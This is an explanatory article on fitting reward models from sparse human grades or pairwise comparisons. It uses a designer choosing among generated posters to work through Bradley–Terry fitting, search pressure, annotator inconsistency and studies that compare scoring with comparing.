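# Learning Reward Models from Sparse Human Scores or by Interactive Preference Elicitation

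## What is learned from human scores, and what is it used for?

A reward model is a learned function that predicts how much a person would like something, such as a text, an image or a robot's way of walking. Engineers build one when a computer can produce far more outputs than anyone has time to look at. The person judges a few of them, a program fits a function to those judgements, and the computer then uses the function's predictions in place of the person's judgements as it searches through the rest. Companies that train chatbots use this method, usually calling it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and designers of robots and photo filters use versions of it.

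Suppose a designer needs a concert poster, and an image generator has made 5,000 of them. She has looked at 40 and graded each from 1 to 10. A program must now find the poster she would like best, using only those 40 grades and the image files.

Each of the 5,000 posters is a *candidate*. A candidate's *true utility* is how good it is by the designer's own considered preference. Nobody can observe this directly, including the designer, but she can give evidence about it through scores and comparisons. A *score* is a number or grade for one candidate on its own, like her 7 for the blue poster. A *comparison* states which of two candidates she prefers. The *reward model* takes a candidate's features (numbers that describe it, such as the share of the page that text covers) and returns a *proxy score*, an estimate of the candidate's true utility.

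A model meant to predict one designer's preferences should learn from her judgments rather than from those of designers in general. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 professional designers judged the same 600 pairs of phone-screen designs. Two designers picked the same winner 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. A model tuned on one designer's answers predicted that designer's choices better than the same model tuned on everyone's pooled answers, even though the pool was 20 times larger.

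In *PosterReward*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 70,000 pairs of generated posters, with AI models instead of people choosing the winners. On the harder of two tests, it picked the human-preferred poster in 86% of pairs, while general-purpose image reward models did so in 41% to 53%. But the test included only pairs on which at least three of four professional annotators agreed, which excludes many pairs on which designers' tastes differ. A model like this would be a sensible starting point for the concert poster, but it would contain no information about her.

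The modern form of the method dates from 2017. Researchers had been teaching machines from comparisons since at least 2011, but mostly on small problems, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues fitted neural networks to people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long, and trained simulated robots to maximise the networks' output. A one-legged robot learned to backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to give.

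### Two ways to fit the model

With scores, the standard method is regression. Write *s*ᵢ for the grade the designer gave poster *x*ᵢ, and *r*(*x*ᵢ) for the model's proxy score. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

loss = Σᵢ (*r*(*x*ᵢ) − *s*ᵢ)²

If the designer gave a poster a 7 and the model returns a 5, that poster adds 4 to the loss, while a one-point error adds only 1. The fitted model's scores are on the designer's own scale, so a proxy score of 8 predicts that she would give the poster an 8.

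Comparisons contain no numbers to regress on, so the program needs an assumption that links choices to utilities. Nearly everyone uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952, in which the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference between their utilities:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Suppose the model gives poster A a proxy score of 2 and poster B a proxy score of 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the designer will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. The probability would be about 95% with a difference of 3, and 50% with no difference.

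Fitting then means making the choices she actually made as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to her choice:

loss = −Σ log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If she chooses A in the example, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If she chooses B, it adds 1.31, and the program shifts the parameters to bring the two proxy scores closer together or reverse their order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on differences in reward.

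Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between proxy scores, adding 100 to every score does not change the predicted preferences. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* makes this point while deriving the loss step by step. The model can rank the posters and estimate how likely one is to be preferred over another, but its scores have no fixed zero, so the designer cannot use them to judge whether the best of the 5,000 is any good.

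The logistic curve also simplifies how people answer. It implies that mistakes vanish as the gap between two candidates grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, whatever the gap.

The program could turn the 40 grades into comparisons. Forty posters make 780 pairs, and on a ten-point scale at least 60 of those pairs must be ties, so one poster has the higher grade in at most 720. But these comparisons all derive from the same 40 judgements, and one careless grade can corrupt up to 39 of them. Some evidence suggests that the conversion also works poorly in practice. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that comparisons derived from ratings of chatbot answers were comparatively weak training data for Bradley–Terry models.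 They suspect that people who rate answers one at a time have different expectations in mind from people who rank them.

The same researchers at Nvidia collected both helpfulness ratings and pairwise comparisons for the same chatbot answers, so the regression and Bradley–Terry losses can be compared fairly directly. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, regression on the ratings scored 93.0 and the plain Bradley–Terry model 91.5. A version that gave more weight to strong preferences scored 92.7. Training the regression model further on comparisons did best, scoring 94.1 after a final adjustment. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the test on the same data with a range of underlying language models, and regression won by a large margin. The two datasets do not match exactly, because the comparisons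 leave out pairs that annotators could not tell apart. Still, these results give little reason to think that comparisons make a better reward model merely because the Bradley–Terry loss is more common.

### Answer format and question choice are separate decisions

The designer's 40 grades are a *fixed batch*, because somebody picked all 40 posters before she graded the first. In *interactive elicitation*, the program instead chooses each question based on the answers so far, using a formula called an *acquisition rule*. A common rule is to ask the question whose answer the model is least certain about. For example, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they meant to show, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most.

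People often run this choice together with the choice between scores and comparisons, as if "interactive" meant "pairwise". Any combination is possible:

| | Fixed batch | Questions depend on earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores** | The designer's 40 grades; the ratings that Wang and colleagues used | Bayesian optimisation from ratings |
| **Comparisons** | The 600 pairs that Peng and colleagues showed to every designer | The clips that Christiano and colleagues selected by disagreement |

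People tend to forget the top right cell. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) lists nine Bayesian optimisation methods, all of which choose their questions adaptively. Two take ratings, six ask the person to pick a favourite from two or more options, and one takes a ranking. Most work on chatbots is in the bottom left cell. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a 2026 course on RLHF, most practitioners there train on pairwise choices and keep ratings as secondary data.

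If an interactive system with pairwise questions beats a batch of scores, we can't tell from the result whether the improvement came from the kind of question or from asking interactively. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by changing one component at a time. In one run they picked the pairs at random, and in another they replaced comparisons with numerical totals. They also tried asking every question at the start of training instead of throughout, which tests the timing of questions separately from how pairs are picked. The answers in these runs were simulated, so the results show how each component affects learning, but not how well people cope with each kind of question.

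### What the reward model steers

Once the program has a reward model, it can grade thousands of posters with almost no effort. How it uses the grades depends on the search method.

The simplest search, *best-of-N*, draws N candidates from the generator and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For the designer, N is 5,000 and the search is just sorting a list. Even a small N can raise the proxy score a lot. Lai and colleagues had 13 image generators each make eight posters per prompt for 250 prompts. For one generator, Flux.1-dev, the proxy score averaged 2.55 across all posters and 7.81 across the best of each eight. Both figures come from the reward model itself, so they don't show how much of the gain a person would notice.

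*Evolutionary search* makes new candidates from old ones. The program selects the members of a population with the highest proxy scores, mixes pairs of them (crossover), makes small random changes (mutation), and repeats. Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms*, applied this to image generators that turn random noise into pictures. They evolved the noise and left the generator unchanged, using populations of 16 over 15 rounds in one set of tests. They warn that without careful tuning, the noise can drift toward values that the generator rarely receives, which lowers picture quality. This search lets the designer look beyond the 5,000 posters on file, but it may also return posters unlike any of the 40 she graded.

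*Bayesian optimisation* is meant for cases where each evaluation takes a lot of time or effort, as it does when a tired person has to judge each candidate. Its reward model, typically a Gaussian process, predicts a value for each candidate and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The acquisition rule uses both to choose the next candidate to show, either because its predicted value is high or because predictions in that region are uncertain. The person responds, the program refits the model, and the cycle repeats, so each question is also a step in the search. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) lists exoskeletons and design tools among the uses of this approach. In *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences*, Li, Liao and Holz (2025) asked people to adjust images by repeatedly picking a favourite from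 a gallery. Even ten settings with ten levels each would allow ten billion combinations, yet people reached a look they were happy with in 9.5 rounds on average, and in 5.9 when the program could draw on models of earlier users with the same theme.

*Reinforcement learning* changes the generator itself. The generator produces candidates, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring candidates more likely. The designer would no longer need to sift through posters, because the generator would have learned to make ones that the reward model rates highly. Lai and colleagues retrained two image generators this way. Most versions subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the generator moves away from its original behaviour.

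That penalty needs a measure of distance, usually the *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence*. For each output the search delivers, we can divide the probability that the search delivers it by the probability that the unaided generator produces it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over everything the search delivers. It is zero if the search changes nothing, and it is a common measure of *search pressure*, which is how far selection moves the outputs from what the generator would produce unaided.

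For best-of-N there is a convenient formula, with natural logarithms:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The pressure is about 1.2 for best-of-8 and about 7.5 for choosing the top poster of 5,000. At these sizes, each doubling of N adds roughly 0.7, so going from 2,500 posters to 5,000 raises the pressure by about as much as going from 50 to 100.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is an upper bound. Its counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The search can at most return the better output every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close when the generator is unlikely to produce the same output twice among the N draws, which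 is a reasonable assumption for posters. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to a wider class of generators, including the diffusion models behind many image tools.

KL divergence measures only how far the search has gone, not whether the designer would be pleased with the result. That depends on how reliable her answers are, since she might grade the same poster differently next week. It also depends on whether increasing optimisation pressure leads to *overoptimisation*, the stage at which proxy scores still rise while true utility falls.

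## How consistent are the scores a person gives?

The designer gives the blue poster a 7 on Monday. If she sees it again on Friday and has forgotten the first grade, she might give it a 5. In an ordinary batch of 40 grades, the reward model gets only one of those numbers, and there is no way to determine from the batch how far it is from her true utility.

A simple formula separates the things that can go wrong. For person *p* and candidate *x*:

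score = *a*ₚ + *b*ₚ × *u*ₚ(*x*) + error

*u*ₚ(*x*) is the candidate's true utility to that person, *a*ₚ reflects how generous the person's grades are overall, and *b*ₚ reflects how widely the person spreads them. The error varies from one occasion to the next, so the same person may give the same candidate a 7 on Monday and a 5 on Friday. Two people with identical taste can give different scores because their *a* and *b* differ. If someone has no preference among the candidates, *u* is the same for all of them, so any differences in that person's scores are error.

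### What happens when people answer twice

Asking a person to score the same items again is a simple way to measure the error in their scores. Researchers who build recommender systems, which suggest films or products, took up the problem early because their programs learn from people's ratings. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver evaluated the noise in such ratings in *I Like It... I Like It Not* (2009). In *Rate it again* (2009), Amatriain and three colleagues proposed asking people to rate items a second time so that a program could clean the data before learning from it.

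Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Rating Roulette* that existing benchmarks for generated text don't record whether human raters agree with themselves. Using a language model as the judge doesn't guarantee consistent scores either. When Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on the same chatbot conversations, the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

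Some human scores are quite stable. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate the similarity of two chatbot answers on a five-point scale, then showed them some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. Different people agreed much less, with a correlation of 0.47 for overall similarity. This is limited evidence that preference scores are stable, because people rated similarity and one point is a quarter of the scale's range.

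Some of the most detailed retests come from research on moral choices. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. People made 60 of these choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order. In the larger of two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three repeated questions where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three that divided people. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

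On one divisive question, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it, so haste does not seem to explain the changes. Boerstler and colleagues also used all of each person's choices to estimate how much priority that person would give each patient. People changed their answers more often when the estimated priorities of the two patients were close, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

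*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found similar results among 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated questions about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour. The rate in a typical pool of annotators may be higher, because only these 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks came back for at least three sessions.

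Keswani and colleagues also fitted models to people's answers. A small neural Bradley–Terry model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. In the least stable group, the error rate also tended to rise with the number of questions since training. Independent mistakes would not cause that rise, so some of these people may have changed how they decided.

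The most relevant retest for chatbot answers is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies whether people like answers that draw on stored facts about them. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called an answer "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better".

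With only 75 judgements, a 95% confidence interval for the overall figure would run from about 57% to 79% even if the judgements were independent, and those from the same person probably are not. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance if taken alone, but the kidney studies make it believable that the difference is real.

### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Suppose that a person has a stable preference between two answers, and that each choice matches it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two choices agree if both match the preference or both miss it:

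agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

An agreement of 68% implies *q* = 0.8, because 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A reward model that captured the person's preferences perfectly would then match only 80% of new answers, because the other 20% would contradict the person's own preferences. The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones.

Boerstler and colleagues report how often people gave their usual answer, which is roughly *q*, so their 86% to 88% on divisive questions should be compared with 80%, not with 68%. The kidney choices still look more consistent than the choices between chatbot answers, but the difference is smaller than the one between the published percentages.

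It is easy to make the same mistake when judging a reward model. The one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, which looks almost as good as the 73.9% at which people agreed with themselves. But self-agreement compares two noisy answers, whereas the model's test compares a prediction with one noisy answer. The right ceiling is about 85%, so there is still room to improve. If the model picks the truly preferred answer with probability *t*, its measured accuracy is

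*tq* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*)

because the model also scores a point when it and the person make the same mistake. With a measured accuracy of 72.8% and *q* = 0.846, *t* comes to about 83%. On these assumptions the model is better than its test score.

The 80% ceiling depends on several assumptions, including that every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that people always answer 36% of the questions correctly and choose between the two answers at random on the rest. They would still agree with themselves 68% of the time (36% plus half of 64%), but even a perfect model could match only 68% of their fresh answers, because it couldn't predict the random choices. Mixtures of easy and hard questions put the ceiling somewhere between 68% and 80%, and the retest doesn't show where.

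The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Someone who remembers their first answer will repeat it even if it was a mistake, and someone with a lasting habit, such as favouring the longer response regardless of its content, will repeat the mistakes it causes. Either would raise self-agreement without bringing the answers closer to the person's considered preference. A model that learned the habit could even beat the supposed ceiling on new answers while serving the person worse. Finally, the formula allows for only two possible answers, while the people in this retest could also say "about the same".

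*Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* uses the term "magic barrier" for the lowest expected squared error that any recommendation algorithm could reach, given how inconsistently people rate. For the posters, it can be calculated from how much the designer's repeated grades differ. If each grade has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the difference between two grades for the same poster has standard deviation √2 × σ. If her second grades typically differ from her first by 1.4 points, σ is about 1, and even a perfect model would typically miss her new grades by about a point. Its squared-error loss, summed over 40 new grades, would be around 40.

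Asking again reduces this kind of error. If she grades each poster three times, the error in the average falls from 1 point to about 0.6. If each choice is right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right 90% of the time. But this takes three times the work, and she could have used the extra time to grade 80 new posters.

### Different people, different scales

If the designer is the only one grading, it does no harm that she never gives more than an 8, because the regression learns her scale along with her taste. But if the grades come from several people, the model may wrongly attribute one person's generosity to the quality of the posters that person saw. A common fix is to subtract each person's average from their grades and divide by that person's spread. This works if everyone graded posters of roughly the same quality, but if one designer got the worst posters, the correction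 hides that difference.

People sometimes use a scale in similar ways. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 outputs of a language model, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. Correlation ignores constant shifts, so two people's scores would correlate perfectly even if one person always scored a point higher. A second statistic that counts such shifts was also very high, at 0.996, but it describes the average of all nine people's scores, which is steadier than any one person's.

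Rescaling cannot help when people interpret the question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to rate how "helpful" an answer is, which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both could pass any retest, since each applies the same interpretation every time. Clarifying the instructions would help more people score the same thing, which collecting more data would not do.

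### Answers without a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues focus mainly on a more basic problem, that people will give a score even when they have no preference. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically, which suggests that many people had been answering to be cooperative.

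Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in PRISM, an RLHF dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. Of the 683 pairs in which one annotator had scored very similar content twice, 136 (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart, which they counted as inconsistent. This figure overstates the problem, because the chatbot's answers differed in about half of the 136 pairs, and different answers can deserve different scores. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, answer and chatbot were all the same, and the two scores were 35 points apart on average.

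The researchers then sorted the 44 by what they thought had gone wrong:

| Classification | Cases | Example from one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the question got 47 and 1 |
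| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

The same person could find the neutral reply about West balanced one day and evasive another. Inconsistent judgments like these still carry some information. If a person chooses A over B 75% of the time, we can reasonably say that they weakly prefer A.

The "no preference" group is harder to accept as it stands. Eighteen of its 25 cases were greetings, thanks and the like, where it is hard to imagine what a 10 would mean. The other seven were factual exchanges, including a correct explanation that one annotator scored 89 and later 15. Most people prefer correct answers to wrong ones, so a scoring mistake seems at least as likely as a missing preference. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting is a matter of interpretation. They also examined only inconsistent cases, so the 44 cannot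 show how often people give the same score to the same content. Only four of the 44 concerned contested values, where the researchers expect non-attitudes to matter most.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, but three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. Across 281 observations of these pairs, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. For a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 89% of annotators gave two scores within 15 points of each other.

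In the paper, removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation in random groups of the same person's scores. They removed the half of annotators with the highest ratios, then drew five annotators at a time and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful.

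A person could end up in the removed half by drawing careful distinctions. Someone who gives 5 to a question about privacy law and 95 to a request for help with stalking has good reason for scores that vary so widely on privacy. The annotators who stayed also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and replacing a mixed panel with a stricter one would flip some close votes even if everyone were perfectly reliable. In the paper's appendix, 17 prompts change label when only the more consistent half votes, and 11 change when only the less consistent half does. So the result shows that harm labels depend on who is on the panel, but it provides little evidence of how many people had no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

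Their practical advice doesn't depend on the 18.6%. They suggest letting people say they are unsure and mixing in repeated items, at least 15 to 20 per person. Similarly, in *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) asked ten people how a robot should behave in 1,800 scenes. Each person unknowingly judged 20 scenes twice, and the final results gave more weight to people whose repeated judgments agreed more often. Twenty repeats add little work to 1,800 scenes, but for the concert poster they would increase the work by half. They would also give only a rough estimate, because a designer who really repeats 80% of her choices could easily repeat 65% or 95% in a sample of 20.

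### What limited attention leaves out

Any of the retests can miss a flaw that the person overlooks every time. Suppose a poster has the wrong date in small print. The designer would hate the poster if she noticed the mistake, but she looks only at the picture and the headline, and gives it an 8 on Monday and again on Friday.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, puts this into a formula for comparisons. The log-odds of choosing A over B, meaning the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B, are

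log-odds = η + β × Δ

Δ is the difference in utility the person would see after full consideration. The multiplier β is how much attention the person gives this comparison, and η is a default leaning, for instance toward a familiar layout. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which η is zero and β is the same for every pair.

Suppose people choose poster A over poster B 55% of the time, a log-odds of 0.2. If they pay full attention (β = 1) and have no default leaning, the posters are nearly equal, with a gap of 0.2. If β = 0.1, the same 55% comes from a gap of 2, which would produce an 88% majority under full attention. Xing describes both comparisons as hard, the first because the posters are close and the second because their difference is hidden. A reward model trained on the choices scores the posters as close in both cases. More answers of the same kind cannot distinguish the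 cases, because they reveal only the product of attention and gap.

If there is no default leaning, averaging still finds the better poster, but slowly. The number of answers required grows with 1/β², so a tenth of the attention requires roughly a hundred times as many answers. With a default leaning, averaging more answers can make the result worse. If the true gap is 1 in favour of A, attention is 0.3 and the leaning is 0.5 toward B's familiar layout, the log-odds of choosing A are −0.2, so only 45% of answers favour the better poster. After 1,000 answers, the majority will almost certainly favour the worse poster, and people will be more confident in that result.

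Xing also shows that the fitted ranking can be wrong when every majority is right. Let the true utilities of posters A, B and C be 2, 1 and 0, and suppose that people choose as follows:

| Comparison | Share choosing the better poster |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60% |
| A against C | 60% |
| B against C | 88% |

This could happen if B and C share a layout, which makes C's weak lettering obvious beside B, while A is in a different style and harder to compare with either. If each pair comes up equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks posters by their total share of wins. A gets 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 and B gets 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28, so the model ranks B first. Collecting more answers would make the three percentages more precise, but the model would still rank B first.

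Whether this happens much in practice is less clear. If each candidate had a single score, the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C would equal those of preferring A to C. Xing checked this in 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The part that failed to add up was 4.2% of the total, against 2.5% expected from sampling noise. The effect is detectable but small, and it could also come from pooling different voters and prompts.

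A second dataset supports the idea that attention, or at least sensitivity, varies a lot. Twenty-five people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, and the most sensitive person responded about six times as strongly to a given difference as the least sensitive. The group averaged 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest differences, which fits the slow, wavering answers about kidneys. Xing suggests recording response times for this reason, and they would probably help identify close calls. But the bar task had no small detail to miss, like a wrong date in small print, and a designer who overlooks the date may well answer quickly. To catch the error, she has to look more closely, and it might help to show her the poster at full size or ask her to read the text before she grades it.

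### Clear differences are mostly safe

Many judgements, however, are not close, hidden or meaningless. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between clearly better and worse answers probably reflect stable preferences. The retests support this, since people almost never changed their minds about the uncontroversial kidney patients. The designer's 40 grades are probably good evidence that she prefers a legible poster to a cluttered one, and a reward model could use them to discard much of the pile of 5,000.

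The search also has to pick the best poster, and the top few will tend to have similar scores, which is where people are least consistent. Often this won't matter, because if the best two are equally good, she loses nothing whichever one the program picks. But the choice matters a lot if they only look equally good and one of them has the wrong date.

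## Is a comparison more reliable than a score?

Suppose the designer gives the blue poster a 7 and the red poster a 5. We can infer from these scores that she prefers the blue one, but if she had told us only her preference, we couldn't infer the scores. A score on a ten-point scale can carry up to about 3.3 bits of information, while a comparison without ties carries at most one. Scores may therefore seem at least as useful as comparisons.

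The formal version of this argument uses the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, which implies that processing a dataset cannot add information about what the data measure. This applies to comparisons derived from grades the designer has already given. But if we ask her to compare the posters directly, she makes a new judgement, which may contain less error than the difference between two grades.

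Suppose the true utilities of the two posters are 7 and 6, and each grade has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the grades has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the grades put the posters in the right order about 76% of the time, if we ignore rounding. Some of that error may come from her standards drifting between grades. When she sees the posters side by side, the drift affects both equally and cancels out. If this cuts the standard deviation of the difference from 1.4 to 1, she gets the order right 84% of the time.

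### Seven tasks in two formats

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether people compare more accurately than they score. They used seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and randomly split each task's 100 participants between two versions. In one, people gave a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. In the other, they saw the items in pairs and picked the one they thought had the larger number.

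To evaluate both versions the same way, the researchers turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. They counted a tie as half an error.

| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, scores | Time, comparisons | Time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
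| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitches of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons had the lower error rate in all seven tasks. The gap was largest for distances between American cities, where the converted scores were barely better than guessing. Comparisons were also faster, but the times cover whole tasks, and the comparison version may have required fewer answers.

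The tagline task is the most like grading posters, but the gap there was only two points, which could easily be due to chance with about 50 people in each version. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so the researchers measured error in these two tasks by counting how often people disagreed with each other. Two people with different tastes would add to this error even if both were perfectly reliable. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that comparisons help people estimate distances, but much weaker evidence that they help people express preferences.

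Fewer errors per answer might not lead to better estimates, because a comparison contains less information than a score. Shah and colleagues tested this on three tasks. They repeatedly drew five people from each version and estimated the true values from their answers, this time using the scores as numbers. For distances, comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores (0.168 against 0.330). They did slightly better for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), and the two were almost equal for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). But comparisons ordered the items better in all three tasks. For distances, their rank correlation with the truth was 0.55, against 0.09 for scores. Someone who only wants to find the best poster needs the order more than the sizes of the gaps.

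### Why the noise in each answer decides

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem about how the error falls as people give more answers. For scores the result is simple. If *n* grades cover *d* posters evenly and each grade has an error with standard deviation σ, the average squared error per poster is

*d*σ² / *n*

With 40 posters and σ = 1, one grade each gives an error of 1, and two grades each give an error of 0.5.

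For comparisons, they used Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, which resembles the Bradley–Terry model but has normal noise in each comparison instead of logistic noise. If every pair comes up equally often and *n* is large enough, the error of the best possible method lies between two multiples of *d*σ²/*n*, where σ is now the noise in a comparison. The multiples depend on how far apart the items are relative to the noise, but not on *n*.

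Both errors therefore shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, so which kind of answer is better depends on how noisy each kind is. If scores are better with 1,000 answers of each kind, they will still be better with 10,000.

Unfortunately, the designer can't use the theorem to work out how much less noisy a comparison has to be. The upper multiple is at least 400,000 times the lower one, so the theorem establishes how fast the error falls but hardly constrains its size. The practical advice is to measure the noise first, by collecting a few answers in each format on items whose true values are known. Posters have no known true values, so the designer could instead repeat some questions in each format, but that wouldn't reveal any mistake she makes every time.

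She also has to decide which posters to compare, since comparing all 40 with each other would take 780 questions. According to Shah and colleagues, she need only compare each poster with a few others, provided that the comparisons connect the whole set well. Their error bound then scales as it would if she compared every pair. She would do badly to split the posters into two groups of 20, compare them thoroughly within each group, and link the groups through a single pair, because any mistake about that pair would shift one whole group relative to the other.

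### What scores can add

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) write in *The Benefits of Diversity* that most published findings favour comparisons. The only exception they know of is *Your 2 is my 1, your 3 is my 9* (2018) by Jingyan Wang and Nihar Shah, who is also the first author of the seven-task experiment. The title refers to *miscalibration*, where people use the same scale differently. Wang and Shah proved that even if we know nothing about how people use the scale, their scores contain useful information beyond the order. A common view had been that only the order of each person's scores was worth keeping in that case.

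For example, suppose you and I each grade one of two posters, assigned by coin flip. You are harsh and would give the worse poster a 2 and the better one a 3. I am generous and would give them a 7 and a 9. Neither of us has ranked the posters, since we each saw only one, so a method that uses only rankings can do no better than guess.

If you get the better poster, you give it 3 and I give the worse one 7, so the worse poster scores 4 points higher. If I get the better poster, I give it 9 and you give the worse one 2, so the better poster scores 7 points higher. Always picking the higher score would be right half the time, which is again no better than guessing. But we can pick the higher score with a probability that grows with the gap, say 50% plus 5 percentage points for each point of difference. We are then right 30% of the time in the first case and 85% in the second, or 57.5% on average.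 This works for any two people who would both grade the better poster higher, because the gaps in favor of the better poster are then larger on average.

The advantage is small, and it matters only when several people share the grading.

Scores can also show whether a candidate is any good. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that a person comparing two poor robot behaviours can at most call them equally good. With ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", the person can call both bad. Kharyal and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people found ratings less demanding than comparisons.

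However, their own method, R4, keeps only part of this information. It takes one behaviour from each rating class, ranks them by the reward model's predictions, and penalises the squared difference between each rank and the person's rating. The loss depends only on the order of the predictions, so adding the same amount to every prediction would not change it. To tell whether a new behaviour is bad, a user would still have to compare its prediction with those of behaviours that people had rated. In robot tests, R4 did at least as well as earlier methods based on ratings and on comparisons. In the study with human raters, Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 beat an earlier rating method, so this result doesn't show that ratings are better than comparisons.

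A plain comparison also leaves out how much better the winner is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which chatbot A corrects a dangerous medical error in one answer, while chatbot B has slightly better style in two others. B wins two comparisons out of three, but most people would rather have A. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only comparisons can always select the most preferred chatbot, because the same comparisons are consistent with different strengths of preference.

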